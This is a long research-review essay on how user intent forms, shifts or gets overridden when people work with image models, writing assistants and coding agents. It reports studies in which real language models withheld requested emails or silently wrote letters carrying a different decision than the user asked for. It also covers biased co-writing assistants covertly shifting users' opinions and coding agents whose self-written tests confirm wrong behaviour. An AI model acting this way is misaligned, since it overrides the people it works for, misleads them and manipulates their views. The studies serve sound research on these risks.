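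People who can't describe what they want have a different problem. *OnomaCompass* (2026) presents a tool for exploring visual textures and compares it with Nano Banana, a recent image model that people instruct in a chat. Participants who could describe a target praised the control Nano Banana gave them, and one said it had faithfully expressed what they requested. But others found it hard to imagine a result before seeing it, or fell back on familiar ideas when they got stuck. Some felt that prompting "can only express what is already in my head". A target-matching experiment can't detect this problem, because it starts by giving participants a finished picture to match.

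## Intentions that form or change while people revise

Target-matching experiments and models of effort such as Castro and colleagues' treat the user's intent as fixed. But the volunteer has no view yet on the lettering or the mood, so they can't convey one. They may also care less about the grey cat than they think.

### Preferences made on the spot

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants also put a price on each bet separately. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

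The usual explanation is that setting a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often work out their preferences when asked rather than recalling them, and that the way of asking affects the result.

Something similar could easily happen with a poster. If the volunteer has to describe the cat, they may say "grey" because colours are easy to name. If they pick from four posters, they may choose the cat with the best expression, whatever its colour. Both answers are sincere, but neither is obviously what the volunteer really wanted.

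People do have some preferences before they start revising. The volunteer, for example, wanted the right date on the poster before anyone asked. Forming preferences along the way matters most when the choice is unfamiliar or when people have to trade one good feature for another, as is true of much of what they ask image models for.

### Learning what you want from the material

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think while they work, regarded this as a normal part of design. In one example from *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), an architecture teacher goes over a student's plan for a school on a slope. The teacher tries a layout, notices that the changes in level create child-sized nooks, and starts treating nooks as something the school should have. Schön described design as a conversation with the materials of the situation, in which each move has unplanned consequences that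 can change the designer's aims.

Kulkarni and colleagues apply this account to prompts, which they call a "reflective design material". They quote Schön's remark that practitioners "do not keep means and ends separate, but define them interactively". Their participants weren't professional designers, but several worked this way. One asked for a Cheshire Cat, preferred the decorative card design around it, and rewrote the prompt to get a filigree frame and circus colours. Another "just started trying to add stuff", liked the new pictures better, and used them to replace the ones already in the invitation.

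A third case is harder to interpret. The participant said the image was close to what they had envisioned, but "definitely not the style that I would have chosen for myself". They had hardly tried other styles for the card because each batch of pictures took so long. They may have found a style they liked or settled for the one they had. Kulkarni and colleagues didn't record what people wanted at the start, so we can't tell which.

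### Standards that move during grading

Even people whose task is to write down their standards change them when they see outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried a tool for setting up automatic quality checks. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. The participants chose criteria and graded outputs with a thumbs up or down, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their grades.

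At least five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and they reinterpreted existing ones. For instance, two participants first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. Another hadn't considered whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

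So the participants needed criteria to grade, but could only find those criteria by grading. According to the paper, more time probably would not have solved this. People adapt their criteria to the outputs of a particular model and prompt, so changing either one can change the criteria again. The paper compares this to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they read more assignments.

The study is small, and the researchers supplied the task, so the participants probably had less settled views than they would about their own products. The question about "#Nike" filled a gap, whereas accepting "most" instead of "all" relaxed a rule the participants had already stated. That may have been sensible if the rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do.

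Drift also makes earlier feedback misleading. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they thought was fine, to stay consistent with their previous grades. A system that learns from such grades would learn what the user used to want.

Preferences can still settle within a session. In a later study with 12 people, Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary chat interface with IntentFlow, which lists the user's preferences beside the text and links each one to the passages it affects. Participants using IntentFlow checked how the text reflected each preference, revised the preferences, and gradually turned tentative ones into a stable set.

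### When the suggestion arrives before the thought

Observing that people change their minds doesn't show that the outputs caused it. Experiments with opinionated writing assistants provide much better evidence, because researchers control what the assistant suggests. These experiments concern the opinions in an essay rather than the colours in a poster.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. It had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad, chosen at random for each person.

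Independent judges then rated the opinion in each sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The effect was largest among people who finished quickly but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the task, so haste explains only part of it.

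The assistants also affected what people said they believed. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Opinions shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small for one person but could be important across millions of users.

Most people didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 30% did when the suggestions contradicted their views, and only 10% did when the suggestions supported them.

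Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed before the task only after they had finished it, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. The assistant had shifted even these recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. Asking users at the end of a session what they originally wanted therefore cannot replace an earlier record, because their memory can change along with their preference.

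#### How the suggestions take hold

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written an essay about social media with a similar assistant. The researchers replayed each session, pausing to ask what the person had been thinking. Participants usually started with their own ideas, such as writing about friends they had made online. Then a suggestion appeared while they were still working out a sentence, and they began to read it. They shifted from working out their own views on social media to deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion.

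Participants readily agreed with the assistant's suggestions. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted a series of criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Others edited the suggestions into their own style or added personal examples, but usually kept the underlying idea. Some people who rejected a suggestion went on to argue against it, so they still wrote about the topic the assistant had raised. Participants nevertheless felt in control because they could always change or delete the text.

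The researchers also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which fits the interviewees' reports that they spent much of their time evaluating suggestions. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in text they typed themselves.

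These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continues what the person has written, so someone already writing about addiction gets more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and it also shows a difference in the topics their essays covered. Both groups covered a narrower range of topics than people writing alone.

#### With opinions on record

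Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, repeated the test with 2,582 people in two experiments. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, and others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing without it. The assistant moved attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the assistant's arguments alone can't explain all of the change.

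Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of assistant users who accepted no suggestions. They weren't a random subset, so the size of the effect on them is hard to estimate. Still, counting the words a user accepts from a model would miss this kind of influence.

The second experiment fixed the main weakness of the 2023 study by recording the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the assistant moved from their recorded positions towards its bias, while those who wrote alone didn't shift.

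The researchers deliberately made these tests strong by giving the assistants a bias and showing suggestions that nobody had asked for. The models are also old; the 2026 paper used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A volunteer who asks for a poster has more time to think before seeing a result, and the image model hasn't been instructed to promote ginger cats. But the model does have defaults, and the volunteer has to evaluate a complete proposal before their own idea is complete.

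### Warnings

In the second experiment, some participants read a warning about the bias before writing and others learned about it straight afterwards, but their attitudes moved as much as everyone else's.

Warnings have worked in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people AI recommendations for medical-themed tasks. Telling them how often the AI was wrong, rather than how often it was right, made them less likely to follow incorrect recommendations and adopt its bias. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with a version of ChatGPT instructed to change their minds. It was less persuasive when people believed it was biased against their party.

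The difference may arise because the AI's contribution is easy to identify in both of these tasks. A recommendation can be wrong, and an opponent in a debate is obviously trying to persuade. In co-writing, the suggestion becomes part of the user's own argument, and users who get a general warning still don't know which of their thoughts to distrust. This explanation hasn't been tested directly, and the warnings also differed, which could also explain the results.

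For image models, a note saying that outputs may reflect the model's defaults would probably help little, because the volunteer already knows they didn't choose the cream background. They can't easily judge how much they would have liked a different one.

### Getting stuck on the first idea

Design fixation means getting stuck in one line of thinking and considering only a narrow set of ideas. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), participants sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar with Midjourney, with Google Image Search or without any source of inspiration. Those with Midjourney showed the most fixation, although an image model could reduce it by showing people things they hadn't thought of. *Inkspire* (2025) summarises the study's result as fewer, less varied and less original ideas, but notes that findings on generative AI and fixation conflict.

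The 2024 paper also describes fixation displacement, in which people stop following the example they started with and follow the AI's output instead. People doing this could feel that they are no longer stuck.

A picture that looks finished may be especially hard to move on from. A pencil sketch of the book-sale poster can leave the lettering and the mood open, but an image model has to draw some kind of lettering. The lettering then looks already decided, though the volunteer never chose it, and the volunteer may never think about it again. More attempts won't necessarily help, because models can also produce a narrow range of designs. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) extends the idea of fixation to the models themselves.

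*Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) presents HAICo, a system designed to separate exploration from refinement. HAICo responds to a request with a grid of short ideas, many from distant fields such as mythology or internet culture. Users choose, edit or add ideas before generating a full image, which they can refine in a separate mode. They can switch modes at any time.

Twenty-four people each made one poster with HAICo and one with ChatGPT, on topics such as spending less time on phones. Both systems used the same underlying models.

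| | HAICo | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas that people turned into images | 2.88 | 2.04 |
| Refinement requests per idea | 1.56 | 2.94 |
| Novelty of the final posters, out of 5 | 3.22 | 2.41 |

Raters found no significant difference in how useful the posters would be for their purpose. The study compares two complete systems, so something other than the early exploration may have made the posters more novel. HAICo also supplied many of the ideas, and an original idea from the system isn't evidence that the user has got closer to what they want.

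Participants disagreed about this. Two felt they had less agency with HAICo because they were guiding and curating its ideas rather than coming up with the core concept. Two others felt more in control than with ChatGPT. Several described the process as co-creation and didn't mind where the ideas came from. Someone with a clear picture in mind may not need the grid, and five participants said ChatGPT remained useful in that case.

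### Discovery and drift

Suppose the volunteer asked for a grey cat and now wants a ginger one. They have discovered a preference if they would still choose ginger with a good grey version beside it, and would stand by that choice later, knowing how it came about. They have drifted if they want ginger mainly because the model drew it, and would have come to want a black cat just as readily. (If they simply failed to notice the colour, their intent may not have changed at all.)

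People can agree with every step of a revision without discovering what they want. The writer who planned to praise social media accepted only criticisms they thought were true. But the assistant had instructions to offer only criticisms, and an assistant with the opposite instructions would have offered true points about the benefits. The writer could judge each sentence but had no chance to judge the assistant's choice of which points to offer. An image model's user is in a similar position if all four cats in a grid are ginger, because they can't compare them with cats of other colors.

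The distinction is less clear for details people had not decided at the start. Suppose one volunteer comes to want a comic mood because the first poster was comic, and another comes to want nostalgia because theirs was nostalgic. Chance has influenced both, but neither has lost anything they wanted before, and on Slovic's view they may have no truer preference. Calling this drift would make almost every creative decision suspect, including the teacher's nooks.

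People who welcome such changes can point out that a first request reflects what the user knew before seeing any output, so holding users to it would ignore what they have learned since. One of the six image-model users interviewed for *Promptify* (Brade, Wang and colleagues, 2023) deliberately generated many versions of a vague idea for a game character and developed the interpretations they liked. A HAICo participant said of brainstorming, "at the first stage, you may not know what you really want".

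Another person interviewed by Brade and colleagues had the opposite worry, that with so much variation between images they might "lose the essence of what I was looking for". The co-writing experiments make this worry more serious, because people can lose track of their original view without noticing. The effect also adds up when many people use the same model. Mor Naaman, who worked on these experiments, called it "the subtlest of manipulations" in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

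The evidence for the benefits is largely people's own reports that they found something better. These reports are weak evidence, because people whose opinions had shifted also said they were in control. The evidence for harm comes from stronger experiments, but they used assistants that researchers had deliberately biased, on political and social questions. For the poster, changing one's mind does little harm and the volunteer is the only judge who matters. It therefore seems reasonable to welcome most changes and keep a note of the few details that should stay the same, though an essay about the death penalty needs more caution.

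### Telling them apart

To help distinguish discovery from drift, researchers can record people's intent beforehand, let some time pass before the final judgement, randomize which outputs people see first, and include a group that works alone. None of the studies below took all four precautions.

| Study | Intent recorded beforehand | Delay before final judgement | Random choice of what people saw | Comparison with working alone |
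|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | No, recalled afterwards | No | Yes, opposite opinions | Yes |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, second experiment | Yes, weeks earlier | No | Partly, one opinion per topic | Yes |
| *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* | No | No | No, only the tool varied | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues | No | No | No | No, compared with ChatGPT |
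| *Who Validates the Validators?* | No | No | No | No |

The most serious gap is the lack of delayed measurements. Dolan notes that the 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the new attitudes lasted for weeks or whether repeated use would strengthen them. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* comes closer to testing whether such effects last. After working with biased AI recommendations on a simulated medical task, people did the task without them and continued to make the same kinds of errors. Removing the AI is a useful check, but it doesn't give people time to reconsider.

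People can record a judgement just before they see an AI's output. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. They changed it in about 33% of cases when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. A poster tool could similarly ask for a rough description before showing the first image. The question itself might create a preference, so the form should make it easy to answer "undecided".

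In a full test with the book-sale poster, many volunteers who want a grey cat could write that down before they start. A randomly chosen half would first see a poster with a ginger cat, and the other half would see an equally good one with a grey cat. Both groups would then revise as they like, while a third group works with pencil and paper. Suppose 40% of those who saw ginger first end up preferring it, compared with 10% of those who saw grey first. The first image would then account for the difference of 30 percentage points, and the pencil-and-paper group would show how many people change their minds without seeing either poster.

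A week later, everyone compares good versions of both posters. If the gap closes because people go back to grey, most of the change was drift. If it closes because more people in the other group now choose ginger, the first image probably helped people discover something they like. If each group still prefers the colour it saw first, the result is ambiguous, because a lasting preference can come from either familiarity or reflection.

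## Accepting an output that was not intended

Suppose the volunteer's last poster has books across the bottom strip, where the sponsors' names should go, and the volunteer downloads it anyway. The volunteer could have at least four reasons.

The volunteer may have seen the books and decided that another revision wasn't worth the trouble, which is settling. They may have overlooked the books. They may have deferred to the system, either by dismissing their own doubt or by not checking because its results are usually right. Or they may have decided that the poster looks better without the strip, which is a case of intent shift.

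An acceptance looks the same in all four cases. One way to tell them apart would be to offer the volunteer a corrected version that takes no effort to get:

| Reason for accepting | The volunteer's view of the missing strip | Response to a free correction |
|---|---|---|
| Settling | Knows it is missing and still wants it | Takes it |
| Overlooking | Thinks it is there, or hasn't thought about it | Takes it after someone points out the difference |
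| Deferring | Has a doubt, or has left the checking to the system | Takes it if convinced that the system was wrong |
| Endorsing | No longer wants it | Keeps the books |

### Settling for good enough

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" for choosing something good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficer sets a standard, considers options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. The users in Castro and colleagues' model also stop early, but they have to know how much further effort would improve the result. A satisficer doesn't need this knowledge, which Simon thought people rarely have.

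Slightly lowering the standard can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. In the example with ten details left to chance, a volunteer who accepts any poster with at least nine details right needs 93 attempts on average, compared with 1,024 to get all ten right. The average falls to 18 if eight correct details are enough, and to six if seven are enough.

In Simon's account, the standard also changes, dropping when the search goes badly and rising when good options are easy to find. A volunteer who first insisted on the strip might therefore stop insisting after ten failures. They would still be settling, as long as they would take the strip if someone offered it.

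Software developers report something similar about coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and run commands for a user. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. These developers were accepting uncertainty rather than a known flaw, because someone who doesn't understand the code can't tell whether it departs from what they wanted.

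### A letter that carried out a different decision

In Yang's experiment, 45 of 60 people sent a suspension letter after asking for a cancellation, and 34 of them then said they preferred suspension. How strongly this shows that people accept outputs they did not intend depends on where their original intent came from.

Participants played the part of someone managing a $10,000 investment in a startup. They ranked their reasons for supporting it and worked with the assistant on a letter recommending it to six other potential investors. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor pulled out $6,000. The participants then signed a statement explaining why they were withdrawing and asked for the cancellation letter. The assistant responded in one of six scripted ways, chosen at random:

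| Assistant's response | People | Sent any letter | Sent a cancellation | Preferred suspension at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 60 | 88% | 88% | 43% |
| Reopened the decision, citing the person's main reason for investing | 62 | 47% | 47% | 65% |
| Reopened the decision without citing that reason | 60 | 55% | 55% | 57% |
| Asked whether the person wanted to hear its view first | 61 | 61% | 61% | 57% |
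| Openly objected, citing the earlier conversation | 57 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrote a suspension letter without pointing out the change | 60 | 87% | 12% | 70% |

When the assistant raised the issue openly, many people sent nothing, but nobody sent the wrong letter. When it silently changed the letter, people sent it about as often as they sent the right one. They also didn't feel contradicted. On a seven-point scale for whether the assistant had questioned their decision, silently changing the letter scored 2.57 and simply obeying scored 2.52.

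The paper doesn't say whether participants could have chosen anything other than complete withdrawal, but since all of them chose it, they probably had little choice. The money was imaginary, and they had just spent some time arguing for the investment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will send a letter that contradicts their instruction, but weaker evidence that they ended up with something they didn't want, because many had little attachment to the original decision even when the assistant did as they asked.

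The comparison also helps interpret the 34. Of all 60 people in the substitution group, including those who didn't send the suspension letter, 42 preferred suspension at the end. That is 16 more than in the group whose assistant obeyed, so the substituted letter probably led about 16 of the 42 to prefer suspension, and the rest probably would have preferred it anyway.

The 11 who still wanted cancellation seem to have overlooked the change, but they may have had other reasons for sending the letter. Participants could only send it, hold it or ask for changes. They reported their final intent only after this step, so the results don't show what they had noticed when they pressed send.

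Asking for changes helped only if the person identified the problem. Someone who said the letter should say they were leaving got a cancellation letter, but someone who commented on the tone got a more polished suspension letter. People can therefore revise an output and approve it without correcting the mistake.

### Whether real models replace decisions

The assistant in that experiment followed a script, but Yang also tested whether six real models would do something similar. In one scenario, the model spent ten rounds talking with a simulated executive who had removed Alex, a senior employee. The executive then asked for a letter that contradicted the conversation, such as an offer to reinstate Alex after repeatedly defending the removal. In the other scenario, the model helped a founder think through taking a company public, but the founder then decided to keep it private and asked for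 an email telling the board.

| Model | Letters about Alex delivered | Delivered letters with unrequested changes | Board emails as requested | Board emails with a different decision | Board emails withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 9 of 26 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 13 of 34 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 29 of 44 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
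| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 8 of 44 | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the emails) | 45 of 45 | 9 of 45 | 0 | 13 | 2 |

Most of the unrequested changes to the letters about Alex were mild, such as an added apology. The changes to the board emails were more serious. In 36 of 90 runs, the email said the company was pausing or delaying its plans to go public, when the founder had decided to drop them.

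The earlier conversation seems to have caused the resistance. Five of the models also received the requests about Alex with no conversation before them, and they wrote all 130 letters. This is roughly the reverse of a lost correction, because the older messages override the newest one.

A model that refuses to write the email at least makes the disagreement obvious. GPT-5.4 and Gemini rarely refused, but the founder would usually have had to read their emails closely to notice the disagreement. Yang designed both scenarios to create a conflict and had the user change direction without giving a reason, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

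### Choice blindness

People can also overlook a change to something they have just chosen, which psychologists call choice blindness. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice with the photograph in front of them. Sometimes the experimenter had secretly swapped the photograph for the one they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident, detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

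Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same thing with AI responses. Fifty people each picked the better response from 20 pairs. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the rejected response on the next page, labelled as the one they had selected, and asked them to explain why it was better. They pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four swaps.

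One participant chose a response that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this rejected response for giving "specific and accurate information".

But some of the other 91% probably noticed that something was wrong and carried on, which is closer to settling or deferring than to overlooking it. In 69 cases, the explanation fitted the response the person had chosen rather than the one on the page. Only 42 explanations clearly drew on the swapped response, and 71 were too vague to classify. Nine people never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

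The design also made the swaps easy to miss, because the explanation page showed only one response. People may not have cared much about their choices, either. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In an earlier study that reversed people's answers to moral questions, participants noticed between a third and a half of the changes. A volunteer who needs the blank strip would presumably be more likely to notice a change than someone comparing two unfamiliar answers about Lucifer.

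Wu also cites later research in which receiving a swapped face influenced the choices people made afterward. So someone can overlook a change at first and later endorse it. Some of the people who sent the suspension letter in Yang's experiment may have done the same, but we can't check because they reported their intent only once, at the end.

### When acceptance becomes training data

Developers often train language models on people's choices between responses. They first train a reward model to give higher scores to the responses people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. If people don't reliably know what they chose, some of this training data may be wrong.

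To find out how much that would matter, Wu trained reward models on data with some of the choices reversed. In a small model, the average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the choices were reversed. In a larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. Accuracy, the usual test, measures how often the preferred response gets the higher score, and it fell much less. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of choices reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.

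Reversing close comparisons did much more harm than reversing the same number of clear ones. This is a concern if people are most likely to make mistakes on close comparisons. Using AI judges instead of people may not help. Most of the 15 models Wu tested corrected a calm false statement about which response they had picked, but they usually abandoned their choice when the user argued for the other response.

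These results don't show that 16% or 91% of real training data is wrong, because in ordinary data collection nobody swaps the response after the person has clicked on it. The problem applies more directly to a product that treats every sent or downloaded output as a sign of approval. A system trained on the letters people sent in Yang's substitution group would have learned to write suspension letters when people ask for cancellation.

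### Choices that users don't see

Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* that designers have concentrated on helping people correct the choices an AI makes on their behalf, such as what to leave out of a summary. They argue that designers have neglected two earlier steps, which are helping people notice a choice and then giving them enough context to judge it.

They describe several ways in which people miss these choices:

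- The choice may be invisible. When a spam filter hides a real message, the inbox contains no sign of it.
- The change may be visible but outside the user's attention. The volunteer may be looking at the cat when the books appear in the strip.
- The user may see that something changed without being able to tell what, because the earlier version is no longer on the screen.
- The user may not realise there was a choice. Someone who has only ever seen ginger cats from a model may not think of colour as something to specify.
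- The user may know about the choice and decide not to look into it, as most people do with terms and conditions.

Glassman describes searching the web for how the chance of having twins changes with age. An AI-generated answer gave rates of 5% to 7% for women over 35, and a second answer on the same page repeated them. The rates seemed high, but they confirmed what Glassman already believed. Both answers had left out two facts from the original page: the figures applied only to women using assisted reproduction, and the rate was even higher for younger women in that group. In another search, two answers about folic acid differed by a factor of ten, and the contradiction prompted Glassman to open the sources.

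People can miss an error more easily when it fits their expectations. Generative models tend to fill gaps with likely details, so an output that differs from what a user wants will often still look plausible.

The paper's example of a better design is a reading tool that shows the complete text but prints less important words in lighter grey. A reader who disagrees with the AI about what matters can still read the grey words. In user studies, people answered questions about a text faster and more accurately with this tool than with ordinary text. An earlier version let readers hide the grey words, which recreated the original problem. The idea is harder to apply to the poster, because there is no complete original to keep on the screen.

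According to Glassman and colleagues, adding a second AI to point out the first one's mistakes doesn't fully solve the problem, because the second AI also makes choices that the user has to check.

### Deferring to the system

Someone who defers may notice the problem, or could easily have noticed it, but trusts the system's judgement more than their own. The clearest examples from real use come from personal messages.

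Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.018% of them, they found signs that people had left important personal decisions to the AI and then acted against their own values. Typically, people sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The second remark suggests that the person had doubts about the message but sent it anyway.

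The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers could count only people who came back to the same conversation and expressed regret. Signs of harm were more common when people treated Claude as an authority, which fits the idea that they were deferring. But people in distress may be more likely both to look for an authority and to regret what they send, so the correlation doesn't show that deferring caused the harm.

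Anthropic reports in its summary of the research that, in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a risk of this kind of harm got more approval than average. Approval fell below average where people appeared to have acted on the AI's advice against their own values. These were different conversations, so they don't show the same people changing their minds, but they do suggest that a rating given on receiving a draft is a poor guide to how the person will feel after sending it. People who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave favourable ratings, perhaps because they hadn't found out that the beliefs were false.

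Developers may defer simply because they have little to check the work against. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) found that developers were more likely to accept suggestions on tasks that felt very familiar or very unfamiliar. A quick look may be enough on a familiar task, but on an unfamiliar one the developer may not know what to look for.

Automated tests don't necessarily catch an output the user didn't intend. Agents often write the tests along with the code, so the user also has to check whether the tests capture what they wanted (*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, 2026). In an example from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent was asked to split a list into pages and made it scroll endlessly instead. Tests written by the same agent could easily confirm that the scrolling works.

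### What usage logs leave out

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examines 9,830 Claude conversations from January 2026. In 85.7% of them, people built on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so this figure doesn't show that most people revise.

About an eighth of the conversations produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. In these, people were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.7 points less likely to check facts. Work that looks finished may discourage questions, but people may also have checked it outside the conversation, by testing the app or showing the document to a colleague.

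Tang and colleagues face a similar problem in their study of 20,574 coding sessions. They identified 16,118 episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant and the developer objected. This count omits departures that the developer overlooked or quietly fixed. Episodes per message fell between early 2025 and April 2026, which could mean that agents got better or that developers objected less.

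Even a developer's decision to keep or delete code does not reliably show whether it did what they intended. *SWE-chat* (2026) reports that about 60% of agent-written code survives into the versions that developers save, although Tang and colleagues cite 44% from the same study. Whichever figure is right, developers may change their minds and delete code that did exactly what they asked, or keep code with a mistake they never saw.

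Researchers can therefore use logs to find departures that people caught, but not to measure the share that people missed. That requires an experiment in which researchers know what each person wanted or plant the departures themselves, as Yang and Wu did.

### When checking works

Seven people in Yang's substitution group sent a cancellation letter, which means they noticed the change and asked for the right decision. Everyone else could have done the same with one message. Developers also catch many departures from their instructions while an agent is working. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 51% when it changed more than they had requested. Their objections matter because agents seldom correct themselves. Among the episodes that Tang and colleagues could see resolved, the agent fixed 91% after the developer objected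 and only 3% without prompting.

Checking an output is easier with something to compare it against. Many developers look at a diff, which shows exactly which lines have changed. In the survey, those who did were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands, without a close look. They may be more careful people in general, and the survey didn't measure how many mistakes they caught.

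Developers who review code carefully don't always check actions as carefully, though. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others. Sixty-nine percent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the amount of code agents produce.

The volunteer has much less to review. By comparing the poster with the written request, the volunteer would notice a wrong date or a missing cat, but would catch the books in the strip only if the request mentioned the strip. Trying to use the output may work better than looking at it again for catching problems with details the request left out. For example, the volunteer will find the books in the way when trying to add the sponsors' names.

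## Questions, choices and controls offered by the system

The volunteer who ended up with books across the bottom of the poster had never mentioned needing a blank strip there. Checking the poster could have caught the problem, but the system could also have caught it earlier by asking, "Does any part need to stay empty?" Mixed-initiative interfaces offer questions, options or adjustable settings, so users don't have to think of every detail and put it into words themselves.

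### When to ask

The best-known account of when a system should step in, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), long predates today's generative models. It sets out twelve principles and illustrates them with LookOut, a program that read a user's email and offered to schedule the meetings mentioned in it.

Under these principles, a system should do something more useful than the user could easily do by hand. It should estimate what the user wants and how uncertain that estimate is, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, choose a good moment, and ask about important uncertainties. Users should be able to start it, stop it and dismiss a bad guess easily, and to refine an incomplete result. The system should also behave politely, keep track of recent interactions and continue learning. When it is unsure, it should do less. For example, when LookOut couldn't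 identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

To choose between acting, asking and waiting, LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. The expected value of acting is

p × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if the user doesn't)

Asking and waiting have formulas of the same form, and the system picks the option with the highest expected value. These illustrative values show how that works:

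| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With these numbers, the system should wait if p is below about 38%, ask if it is between 38% and 71%, and act if it is above 71%. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is absorbed in other work. Lowering the window's value from 0.2 to 0 to reflect this raises the threshold for acting to 78%.

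When a user requests a poster, the system only has to choose between asking a question and guessing, since waiting makes no sense once the user has said they want one. Suppose a wrong output causes the user 10 units of lost time and annoyance, and a question that settles the matter causes 2. If the model's guess is right with probability p, guessing causes 10 × (1 − p) units on average, so asking is better when p is below 80%. At 60%, guessing causes 4 units on average, and asking saves 2 of them. At 90%, guessing causes only 1, and the question isn't worthwhile.

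How sure the system should be before it proceeds without asking depends heavily on how bad a mistake would be. If making a new poster takes seconds and the penalty for a wrong one is only 3 units, the system should ask only when its guess is right less than a third of the time. If an agent might spend hours on the wrong project, with a penalty of 100 units, it should ask unless it is at least 98% sure.

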